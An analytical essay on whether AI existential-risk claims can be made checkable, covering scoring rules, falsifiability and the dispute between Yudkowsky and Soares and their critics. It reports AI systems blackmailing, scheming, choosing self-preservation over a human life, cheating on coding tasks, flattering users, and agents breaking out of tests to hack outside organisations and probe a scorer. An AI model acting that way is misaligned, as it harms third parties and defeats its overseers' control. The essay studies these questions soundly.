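# Checkable predictions about AI existential risk: the case for demanding them and the ways they distort debate

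## What makes a prediction checkable

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers' estimates of this risk differ by several orders of magnitude. Critics on each side often tell the other to replace generalities with forecasts that events could prove wrong. The effect of this demand depends on what exactly the forecaster has to state and on how the audience treats an argument that comes without a forecast.

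The standard definition of existential risk makes forecasts hard to check. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) sorts existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity dies out early, stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape but is later ruined. The last three leave people alive and count as existential catastrophes only if they are permanent. An observer in 2060 could report that humans had lost control of their affairs, but not that they would never regain it. Extinction seems easier to check, but it has to be *premature* to count. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

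P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often given without a date or conditions. The figures are mostly not comparable because they refer to different outcomes or rest on different assumptions. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, estimated in 2023 that there was about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Safety Institute, also gives 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put his figure below 0.01% in 2024, but he gave no date by which the catastrophe would occur, so his estimate is no easier to check than the higher ones.

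An estimate of existential risk expresses a degree of belief. Bostrom describes the relevant probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available, and he adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. One can still test degrees of belief against events if the forecast has the right parts.

A checkable prediction has a defined event, a date, an agreed way to settle whether the event happened, and a probability. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) carried Christiano's more recent warning of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The warning loosely describes an event but gives no date or probability. Careful drafting does not always make a question checkable. Metaculus, a website where forecasters submit probabilities and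 receive scores, ran a question on the arrival of artificial general intelligence with ambiguities so serious that it might never have been settled.

### Turning a warning into a question

On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing on AI for members of Congress. One speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." The quotation is from NBC News, as cited in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

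News outlets differed on what the year measured. NDTV Profit took it as the time left to set up safeguards. The headline of SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026) made it a conditional forecast that without safeguards, humans will lose control, perhaps within a year. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* put the sentence right after Hinton's comment that many researchers now expect superintelligence in a few years, so the year reads as an arrival date for superintelligence. The same ten words were therefore reported as three predictions, each of which would need a different test.

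If someone wants to score Hinton on it anyway, the easiest event to settle is an act of Congress. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Whether it becomes law by 16 September 2027 will be a matter of public record. But that is a forecast about legislators, and Hinton could think the bill has no chance of passing without contradicting his warning. It is also unclear whether the bill would count as "acting" in his sense, since he told reporters "We need to slow down" and the ability to shut models down doesn't slow anything until someone uses it. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a much stronger bill that Sanders and Representative Greg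 Casar unveiled a week after the briefing, which would also create a federal agency for advanced AI. A question writer would have to choose between the two bills, and Hinton's sentence doesn't indicate which one to use.

The SBS reading comes closer to the point of the warning, because it concerns AI. A workable version might run as follows:

> Between 17 September 2026 and 31 December 2027, will an AI system keep operating for seven days or more after its developer has tried to shut it down? The answer is yes if the developer or a US federal agency publicly reports by 31 March 2028 that this happened, and no otherwise. The question is void if Congress first enacts a law requiring developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

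This has an event, a date and a source to settle it. The three and a half months beyond the year are a guess at what "not much more" means. It still lacks a probability, because Hinton did not give one, and "maybe" could mean 30% or 70%. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) gives his best-known figure as odds of 10% to 20% that AI wipes out humanity. That figure can't be used here because it is for a far worse event and has no date. A question writer could complete the prediction by putting in 30%, but that would be the question writer's estimate, not Hinton's.

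The question above leaves out much of what Hinton meant. He was talking about when action stops working. A surgeon who gives a patient a year to have a tumour removed isn't proved wrong if the patient feels well in month fourteen. Similarly, a quiet 2027 would be consistent with the chance to act having passed unnoticed, but the question would count it against Hinton. Seven days of defiance is also much less than permanent loss of control; the threshold is low because nobody can observe "permanent". If Congress heeds the warning, the question becomes void, so Hinton would get no score for the outcome he wanted.

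The source used to settle the question can also miss incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and tried to erase the traces. A developer that failed to notice such an episode would file no report, and the question would wrongly settle as "no".

Other warnings are easier to turn into checkable predictions. *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hinton also told the Guardian that AI could set off a large accident within a year, such as a temporary blackout of financial systems or power grids. People notice blackouts, and investigators look into their causes. This warning lacks only a probability in place of "could", which is as true at 2% as at 60%.

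People other than the forecaster can also add precision to a prediction. In November 2026 the Danish tabloid B.T. published an article by Sanganee (2026), *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, under a headline in which a Nobel-winning professor, Hinton, warns that AI will kill us in three years. That same week, NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026) attributed a three-year figure to Christiano, who had told a conference in Toronto that he saw a high risk of humans losing control of AI within that time. In NTV's account, Hinton recalled that he had spoken of AI possibly passing human intelligence within ten years, and called Christiano's view worrying. If B.T.'s three years have the same origin, a risk became a certainty, loss of control became death, and Christiano's forecast was attributed to Hinton. Anyone who scores public figures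 on their predictions therefore has to start from what those figures said themselves.

### Scoring a probability

Once a question has been resolved, a scoring rule can grade the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

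The useful property of this rule shows up before the outcome is known. Take someone who privately believes that an event is 60% likely. If she reports 60%, she expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she reports 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In general, with belief *q* and report *r*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

Her report does not affect the first term. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* equals *q*. A *proper scoring rule* is a rule under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

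Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.48 if she honestly reported 60% and 0.40 if she claimed certainty, so she would have an incentive to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The person with the 60% belief expects a penalty of 0.67 for reporting 60% and 0.98 for reporting 90%, so honest reporting is again the better choice. The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1, where many people place AI catastrophe. Suppose that one forecaster gives a severe AI accident 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and the accident happens. Their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who said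 0% receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier rule and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic one. Anyone who thinks the argument is about the difference between "very unlikely" and "practically impossible" has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

The guarantee is narrow in both cases. Honest reporting minimises the expected penalty, but people who care more about applause than the penalty have other incentives. A proper score also rewards people for saying what they believe, which doesn't help if their beliefs are poor.

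### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster's beliefs can be poor in calibration, discrimination, or both. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Three hypothetical forecasters each answer the same 100 questions, of which 20 turn out "yes". Anna answers 20% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the events happened, but her forecasts don't show which events were more likely. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16. Ben gives 80% to a group of 20 questions, of which 16 come true, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 come true. He is as well calibrated as Anna and also separates the likely events from the unlikely ones, so his average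 is 0.07. Carla separates them just as well, using the same two groups, but gives 60% to the likelier group and 40% to the other. Her average is 0.176, slightly worse than Anna's, because her probabilities are far from the actual rates of 80% and 5%.

Anna repeats the base rate, the frequency with which events of that kind occur. This is a reasonable method for house fires, but the end of humanity has no past frequency to repeat. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts. If the shutdown question above resolves as "no", someone who said 30% receives a Brier penalty of 0.09, but that one result doesn't show whether the person's 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time.

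### Three strengths of the demand

The call to "make predictions" can express any of three norms. Under the *weak norm*, predictions are welcome. Under the *credential norm*, the audience expects them of anyone who claims authority as a forecaster. Under the *strict norm*, an argument doesn't count at all without them. People switch between these norms, often within a single exchange, and a good argument for one may not support another.

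The online essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* states the credential norm clearly. It criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to kill everyone and has belittled the forecasters on Metaculus for being slow to update. To earn "forecaster prestige," the essay argues, a person must register forecasts in advance, word them so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking. The reasoning is hard to fault, because anyone who claims to predict better than others is making a comparative claim about accuracy, and scores can test that claim. The same standard applies to a doubter who puts the risk at 0.01% and claims superior judgment.

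Yudkowsky's arguments about AI can have value even if he has no forecasting score. A strict norm would treat them as worthless until he had one, but the essay doesn't go that far and accepts that informal discussion may stay vague. Readers can examine the premises of an argument that a particular training method will produce systems with unwanted goals without knowing how well its author did on last year's forecasting questions.

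An example from Bostrom counts against the strict norm but not the credential norm. A cave is unsafe for a person who cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside, and staying out can be reasonable without any forecast about the lion. Senator John Kennedy, the only Republican at the Sanders briefing, reasoned similarly afterwards. SBS News quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity as a superior, independent species would have to be taken seriously. For such a decision, it is enough to know that the risk exceeds some threshold. A defender of the strict norm can answer that anyone can imagine a lion in any cave, and that without tests nobody can tell the dangerous caves from the safe ones. This worry is fair, but it calls for some reason to suspect a lion, and tracks at the entrance would provide one as well as a dated forecast would.

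The weak norm needs much less defence, because a volunteered forecast gives other people something to check and a forecaster who declines loses nothing. But this also means it cannot settle the dispute over how far people should be penalised for declining. Those who favour a penalty argue that vague warnings escape refutation. The market pundit in the essay on track records, for example, keeps saying that trouble is brewing and takes the credit after every sell-off. Their opponents argue that demands for precision reward bluffing, because a confident date and percentage will impress an audience more than an honest admission of ignorance.

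## When a claim about AI catastrophe can be falsified

The complaint that vague warnings escape refutation goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in the 1930s, he proposed that a theory counts as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. His example was "All swans are white." No number of white swans can prove this, because the next swan may be black, but one black swan refutes it.

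"AI will never wipe out humanity" is falsifiable because a single extinction would refute it, although nobody would be left to observe the refutation. "AI will one day wipe out humanity" is not falsifiable, because however long people survive, the extinction could still be ahead. Adding a date makes the warning falsifiable, since anyone alive in 2041 could refute a prediction that AI will wipe out humanity by 2040. But if someone predicted that this would not happen by 2040 and was wrong, nobody would be alive to report it.

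Most people in the debate aren't certain of either claim. Neither survival nor extinction would contradict a 30% forecast of extinction, so Popper's criterion, read literally, doesn't apply to most forecasts people make.

### Evidence by degrees

Bayesian reasoning, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, treats refutation as a matter of degree. An observation counts for one theory against another to the extent that it was more probable under the first. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the observation under one theory divided by its probability under the rival, and it determines how far a reader should move:

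odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Betrayal and Loyalty are two invented theories about the AI systems that current training methods produce. According to Betrayal, these systems cooperate while they are weak and turn on people once they can win. According to Loyalty, they keep cooperating. A reader gives Betrayal a probability of 20% and Loyalty 80%, or odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose the two theories imply the same probability for every event until some system is strong enough to win. Under both, for example, there is a 95% chance that next year's chatbots will be polite and helpful. When the chatbots turn out that way, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. The reader stays at 20%, even after a thousand more polite chatbots. She can't learn which theory is right until a system is strong enough to win, and by then it is too late to use the answer.

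Now suppose the two hypotheses give different probabilities for one earlier event. Under Betrayal, there is a 30% chance that within a year some developer will report that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did serious harm nobody had asked for. Under Loyalty, the chance is 10%. If the report comes, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the reader's probability for Betrayal rises from 20% to 43%. If the year passes without a report, the ratio is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, and her probability falls to 16%. Both results are evidence, though neither refutes either hypothesis. Six such reports, if each were independent evidence with the same ratio, would multiply the original odds by 729 and raise her probability above 99%.

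Before the year starts, the reader puts the chance of a report at 14%, and the average of her two possible conclusions, weighted by their probabilities, is the 20% she began with. So if an event would raise someone's confidence in a claim, its failure to happen must lower that confidence. Someone who takes an AI's bad behaviour as proof of hostility, and its good behaviour as proof that the hostility is well hidden, breaks this rule.

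The numbers in this example are made up, and people in real disputes seldom have any. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2025) argues that falsifiability is the wrong test. He evaluates a theory by how strongly the evidence supports it, which is usually a matter of judgment that can't be expressed as a number. Nineteenth-century flat-earth theories were falsifiable, because they implied enormous distances between the southern tips of Africa and South America, which any sailor could check. Atomic theory was unfalsifiable for most of its history, because its supporters held that atoms were far too small to detect. Norton accepts that unfalsifiability can be a sign that a theory lacks evidence or that its supporters dodge it. Critics of AI doom accuse its best-known proponents of both faults.

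### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the accusation of unfalsifiability at greatest length. All three are founders of Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work environments for training AI systems and says it aims to automate all work in the economy. The company would lose its market if governments halted AI development. The essay acknowledges at the start that critics think its authors' work will destroy the world, but it doesn't explain what the company sells. This financial interest doesn't make their premises false, but it is a reason to check how they chose their evidence. Their opponents also have interests, including sales of a book.

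*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI systems built with methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The argument that this thesis is unfalsifiable has three premises.

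**A theory of current training methods should predict something about current systems.** Today's methods have already produced many AI systems. Barnett and colleagues ask for some testable consequence in these systems, and they call a theory without one "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a murderous superintelligence as evidence.

This is a fair request, but a theory of training can imply that a behaviour appears only above some level of ability. A reader made this point when the essay by Barnett and colleagues reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader's example was a model that deceives its trainers by responding to training in the way they want. If a person can devise such a strategy and current models can't, its absence from current models is little comfort about later ones. That explains why an early test might come out negative.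 It doesn't excuse the theory from testing altogether, because if ability is what holds the behaviour back, signs of it should become more common as models improve. (Yudkowsky's broader defence, that endpoints are easier to predict than paths, is a separate argument.)

Another commenter, whom the others call David, objected that the essay dismisses the book's arguments merely for not being empirical. A sound deduction needs no experiment, but the book's deduction starts from a premise about what training does to a neural network, and logic alone cannot establish that premise.

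**Yudkowsky and Soares name no such test.** In support of this premise, Barnett and colleagues describe the chapter that contains the book's main argument. It has a dialogue of about 800 words between two alien creatures and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company and its AI, and in their judgment it has "effectively zero empirical research". The nearest thing to evidence that they find is in the book's online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares offer six cases:

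- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several companies' models chose to let a human die to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
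- OpenAI's ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the six cases on the list are what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives", and that they contrast sharply with the theory, attributed to AI companies, that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They conclude that a theory of "human drives" explains all six cases better, and that the list therefore supports the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

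The two sides are comparing different pairs of theories, so each can think the list supports its view. Suppose "alien drives", "human drives" and "easy to make nice" each start with a probability of one third, and a list like this had a 60% chance of turning up under alien drives, 60% under human drives and 10% under easy to make nice. After seeing the list, a reader should put alien drives at 46%, human drives at 46% and easy to make nice at 8%. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that the list had made their theory more probable, and their critics would be right that it gave no reason to prefer alien drives to human ones. To conclude that the list favours human drives, the critics need to show that it was substantially more likely under human drives than under alien ones. Saying "people do that too" doesn't show this, because an alien mind that had learned to act by imitating human writing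 would also do things that people do.

The "human drives" theory has to pass the same test of falsifiability as its rival, and it fits a very wide range of behavior. People have lied, hoarded, sacrificed themselves and committed genocide. It is hard to think of anything a chatbot could write that no human would write, so the theory rules out very little unless its supporters say which human drives they expect to see and how often.

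Barnett and colleagues also point out that the behaviours are rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, aren't antisemitic. Rarity matters less for judging danger than for judging what a typical system is like, because a system that holds ten million conversations a day and misbehaves in one out of a million will misbehave ten times a day. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should accept AI systems that are morally similar. But moral similarity is one of the things the six cases are supposed to help decide.

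A reader of the reposted essay called the question of alien preferences a red herring, arguing that humans differ in what they want and that a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would also bring a high risk of disaster. If that is right, the "human drives" theory could be true and the book's conclusion could still follow. Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged the repost, agreed that the dangers of an AI with human-like motives deserve discussion but thought that one essay couldn't cover everything. The reader's objection shows that the essay refutes less than it seems to, but the objection also abandons the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares actually make.

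Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares fit new evidence to their theory afterwards. By this account, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, yet they maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along. The essay quotes their explanation of why friendly chatbots don't count against them, which is that developers trained the systems repeatedly until they said friendly things, so those statements reveal little about what is inside. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could similarly suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence.

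The explanation is better than the cookie analogy suggests. If training produces friendly talk whatever the system's underlying goals are, friendly talk is about equally probable under both theories, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. People dismiss the idea of a poisoner at the office because they know colleagues hardly ever poison each other, but nobody has a comparable frequency for superintelligent systems. Giving more weight to hostile behaviour than to friendly behaviour is also consistent, because developers train against hostility, which makes it more surprising when it persists. But because of the balance described above, Yudkowsky and Soares can count the six cases in their favour only if they accept that a year without such cases would have counted against them, and that millions of uneventful conversations do count against them a little.

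Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book and describes MIRI's predictions as things "we" have been saying for years, argues that events are confirming the theory. He lists emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies (measurable stand-ins for what developers want, such as passing a test in place of writing good code). If MIRI did predict these in advance, the third premise is partly wrong. But Sabien gives no dates or probabilities, and he doesn't say how much of each behaviour the theory led MIRI to expect. Because a forecast of "some deception" would fit many different outcomes, his remark shows at most that the general direction was right.

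The essay also makes two complaints that are hard to reconcile. It says that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict visible plots, then it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. Norton describes a similar inconsistency in responses to creationism. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences declared that nobody could meaningfully test creation science, and in 2008 it set out evidence that refuted some of its claims. The essay's two complaints could be reconciled if Yudkowsky and Soares replaced a testable theory with an untestable one as the evidence came in, which they might have done. Showing this would take dated quotations from before and after the change, but the essay only summarizes their record.

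### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

People had been having versions of this argument for years on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it. *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposed that AI companies stake their reputations on testable claims about controlling their systems. A commenter called 1a3orn replied that the people who worry about extinction could do this themselves, by making surprising predictions other than that everyone will die. 1a3orn was mainly criticizing MIRI, whose researchers, as 1a3orn understood them, put the chance of doom above 99% because of a deep insight into the nature of intelligence. 1a3orn argued that such an insight should also yield confident predictions about the years before the catastrophe, just as people would want someone who predicted an asteroid strike to say where in the sky to look for it.

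The commenter who answered was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, since the answer cites one of his scenario forecasts as the commenter's own. He compared the dispute to one about a dog in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog have also predicted that the fire will grow and that the room will get hotter and brighter. These predictions can fail, but they only distinguish the pessimists from people who think the fire will go out, not from someone who agrees that it will grow but thinks the dog will somehow be fine. Similarly, he argued, people worried about AI had said about a decade earlier that general AI would probably arrive within their lifetimes, that it would act as an agent and not as a mere tool, and that companies would race to build it at the expense of safety. Those predictions were evidence against the view that AI was a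 distant prospect, but they can't be evidence against a critic who expects the same kind of AI and thinks it will behave well.

He concluded from this that falsifiability is symmetric. If two theories make the same predictions up to the present, supporters of each are equally entitled to call the other unfalsifiable. 1a3orn rejected the fire analogy and compared the doom theory to a prophecy of supernatural punishment, for which people would want to see a miracle or two before repenting. Kokotajlo thought the real disagreement was over which analogy fits. Neither analogy settles that, because each uses a case where the answer is already clear to most people, who know that fire harms dogs and don't expect supernatural punishment.

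In a later exchange on the same forum, Kokotajlo made the claim more precise. He argued that calling a theory unfalsifiable only makes sense as shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, in which case the rival is just as unfalsifiable. Martin Randall disagreed, using an example about the colour of the sky. Theory X implies that the sky is green, theory Y implies that it is not green, and theory Z implies that it could be either. Looking out of the window can contradict X or Y, but not Z. Randall argued that Z is therefore unfalsifiable in the ordinary sense, whatever its rivals are, and that critics of MIRI were using the word in that sense. He also noted that "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again" differ in this respect, since a return tomorrow would refute the second, but an ordinary day tomorrow would refute neither.

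Kokotajlo answered that an ordinary day does count slightly against a return, and that enough ordinary days could bring the probability close to zero. He handled Z in the same way, by comparing it with a rival theory. Suppose that Z gives green and blue 50% each, while the rival gives blue 100%. If the sky turns out to be blue, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 against Z. Z has not been refuted, but it has become less probable relative to its rival. This recovers much of what Popper wanted, because vague theories do worse than bold ones that turn out to be right. The result depends on the rival, since a blue sky would not have counted against Z relative to another theory that also gave each color 50%.

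Randall seems right about what "unfalsifiable" means, and Kokotajlo about what an audience can learn. A reader deciding whether to believe MIRI or Mechanize needs an observable outcome that they predict differently. If there isn't one, calling either theory unfalsifiable is no reason to prefer the other, and the reader can only judge by how plausible each was to begin with. Kokotajlo advises sceptics in this position to say openly that they start from a low estimate of doom and don't expect evidence to change it in time.

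Extreme confidence in either theory can't come from observations that both predict equally well. Such observations have a combined likelihood ratio of 1, however many there are, and raising the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 99% takes a ratio of about 400. So someone at 99% must have started there or got there by argument, and other people can reasonably ask to see the argument. The same goes for someone at 0.01%, who would need a ratio of about 2,500 in the opposite direction to get there from 20%.

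### Untestable in principle and untestable in time

Part of the confusion comes from using "untestable" for two different problems. Some claims are untestable in principle, because no observation could count for or against them. A prediction that catastrophe will come "one day", with no date given, is close to this. So is the claim that an AI system is secretly hostile, if its proponent would accept any behaviour as confirmation. Other claims can be tested in principle, but nobody can run the test soon enough or safely enough to use the result. An example is "The first superintelligence built with current methods will kill everyone." Testing this would mean building one, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

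Evidence can still bear on parts of a claim of the second kind. No one has fought a global nuclear war, but people know what one bomb does to a city, and they can reason from there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the premise researchers can examine today is that training gives AI systems preferences their developers didn't intend. Barnett and colleagues dispute it with a theory of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who love ice cream. The critics answer that "you do get what you train for." Evolution acts only on genes, they argue, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network, much as learning does in a brain. A child who grows up where everybody thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

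That is a theory of current methods, so by the essay's own standard it should predict something about current systems. The cheating on coding tasks seems to count against it, since Anthropic presumably wanted working code. A defender can reply that a model whose training rewards passing tests has learned to pass tests, so the developers got precisely what they trained for. But then the slogan no longer distinguishes the critics from Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry that what developers reward differs from what they want. To be testable, the slogan has to mean that developers get roughly what they *intended*, and someone has to specify how often they can fail before the failures count against the theory.

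The claim that humanity gets only one try can't be tested in time. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas then have to work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues think AI will become safe the way cars and planes did, as developers release versions, watch for trouble and fix it. They see a long middle range between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. They place Microsoft in this range because nobody could easily switch it off, but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect that AI systems in this range will be able to resist control in some circumstances and that developers will have time to correct them. As evidence, they say OpenAI's models became far easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company found problems and patched them.

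The iteration thesis is hard to falsify, so it does poorly by the standard the essay sets for others. A year with few problems supports it because the fixes are working, and a year with many seems to support it too, because developers are finding problems that they can then fix. Only a disaster that nobody can fix would clearly contradict it. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 does little to settle the matter, since Yudkowsky and Soares also expect developers to be able to correct systems that are too weak to resist. Discovering a long middle range wouldn't settle it either, because their appendix compares AI to captive dragons that would roast their owners once fully grown, whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist and so provide no evidence about whether slow growth helps. That is a reasonable objection to the analogy, but it doesn't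 identify an observation that the two sides would predict differently.

Supporters of the thesis could make it testable by predicting, for example, that serious incidents per million hours of use will fall from one generation of models to the next, or that a type of failure will not recur within a year of being fixed. A rise in incidents, or a series of recurring failures, would then be evidence against iteration well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares could predict the opposite. If they declined because their theory fits both results, readers would know that neither result supports it.

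### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. The same month, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Neither company had authorised the breaches. Both sides of the debate over AI existential risk had put their views in writing before these events.

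On MIRI's side, Sabien's 2025 list already included deception and hacking, and the six cases included scheming and self-spreading programs. On the other side, Barnett and colleagues had written in November 2025 that AI systems would come to resist control in some circumstances. They had also named "reward hacking" (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) as one of the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already did it. So each side can point to a sentence that fits. Neither had given a probability that agents would attack outside organisations within a year, so readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio and can only estimate one by guessing what each theory implied.

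The incidents seem much less likely if making AI systems nice is easy, so that view should lose support. It is harder to tell from the incidents whether AI systems have alien or human drives. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in finding out how the test's scorer worked. A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares can call this a strange goal that nobody intended, pursued at the expense of outsiders. Barnett and colleagues can call it reward hacking, which they had predicted. The behaviour also fits human drives, since a student might break into the school office to look at the marking scheme.

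One argument in the essay has become weaker. Barnett and colleagues discounted the odd behaviour that people provoke with deliberately misleading prompts, because they saw no reason to think a superintelligence would work among people trying to trick it. But the break-in at Hugging Face came out of a developer's own test. A sceptic can still say that the agents' task was hacking and they hacked the wrong target, so the failure was more one of containment than of motive. That is a fair reason to treat the case as weaker evidence than an attack by an agent doing office work would be.

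The incidents are also relevant to the iteration thesis. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the run. Supporters of iteration can cite the company's response, while critics can point out that an agent had again got past its restrictions. The November 2025 essay doesn't specify how many such repetitions would count against iteration, nor does Sabien's comment specify how many successful interventions would count against MIRI.

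## Whether confidence about the outcome requires predictions about the path

When people ask Yudkowsky for forecasts of incidents like these, he answers that the end is easier to predict than the way there. In an earlier forum debate Barnett called this a "cop-out". Forecasters normally do better on the near future than on the distant future, and he saw no good reason why AI should reverse the pattern. His complaint belongs to a more general argument:

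1. A person can be nearly certain of an outcome only if they have a detailed causal model of how it will come about.
2. A detailed causal model also constrains what happens before the outcome.
3. So someone who can name no earlier event on which they differ from their rivals should be less certain of the outcome.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a model can imply the same predictions about earlier events as its rivals. Someone who holds such a model could not name an earlier event on which the models differ.

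### Easy calls

In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first premise. They divide questions about the future into hard calls and easy calls. The hard calls include when a technology will arrive and what the headlines about AI will be in two years. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know whether humanity has ten years left, but they think it is easy to call what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence anytime soon. *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, quotes the main passages.

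Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* reproduces the examples behind this distinction. It is safe to predict that a lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody can foresee how the buyer will choose numbers or which numbers will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. In such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "we know where almost all paths lead." A participant in the forum debate added the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is one half to the sixtieth power, or about one in a billion billion.

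These cases refute the first premise as stated. People can be nearly certain of an outcome without a model of the path if they have good reason to think that almost every path leads to that outcome. Each example comes with such a reason. The odds of a lottery follow from its rules, physicists know how heat flows, and they measure a half-life by observing many atoms of the same kind. But nobody has a comparable law for superintelligence. Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the kind of confidence people have in natural laws, and guesses that even Yudkowsky and Soares aren't quite that sure. *Book Review* endorses their conclusion but adds "probably" before "dies".

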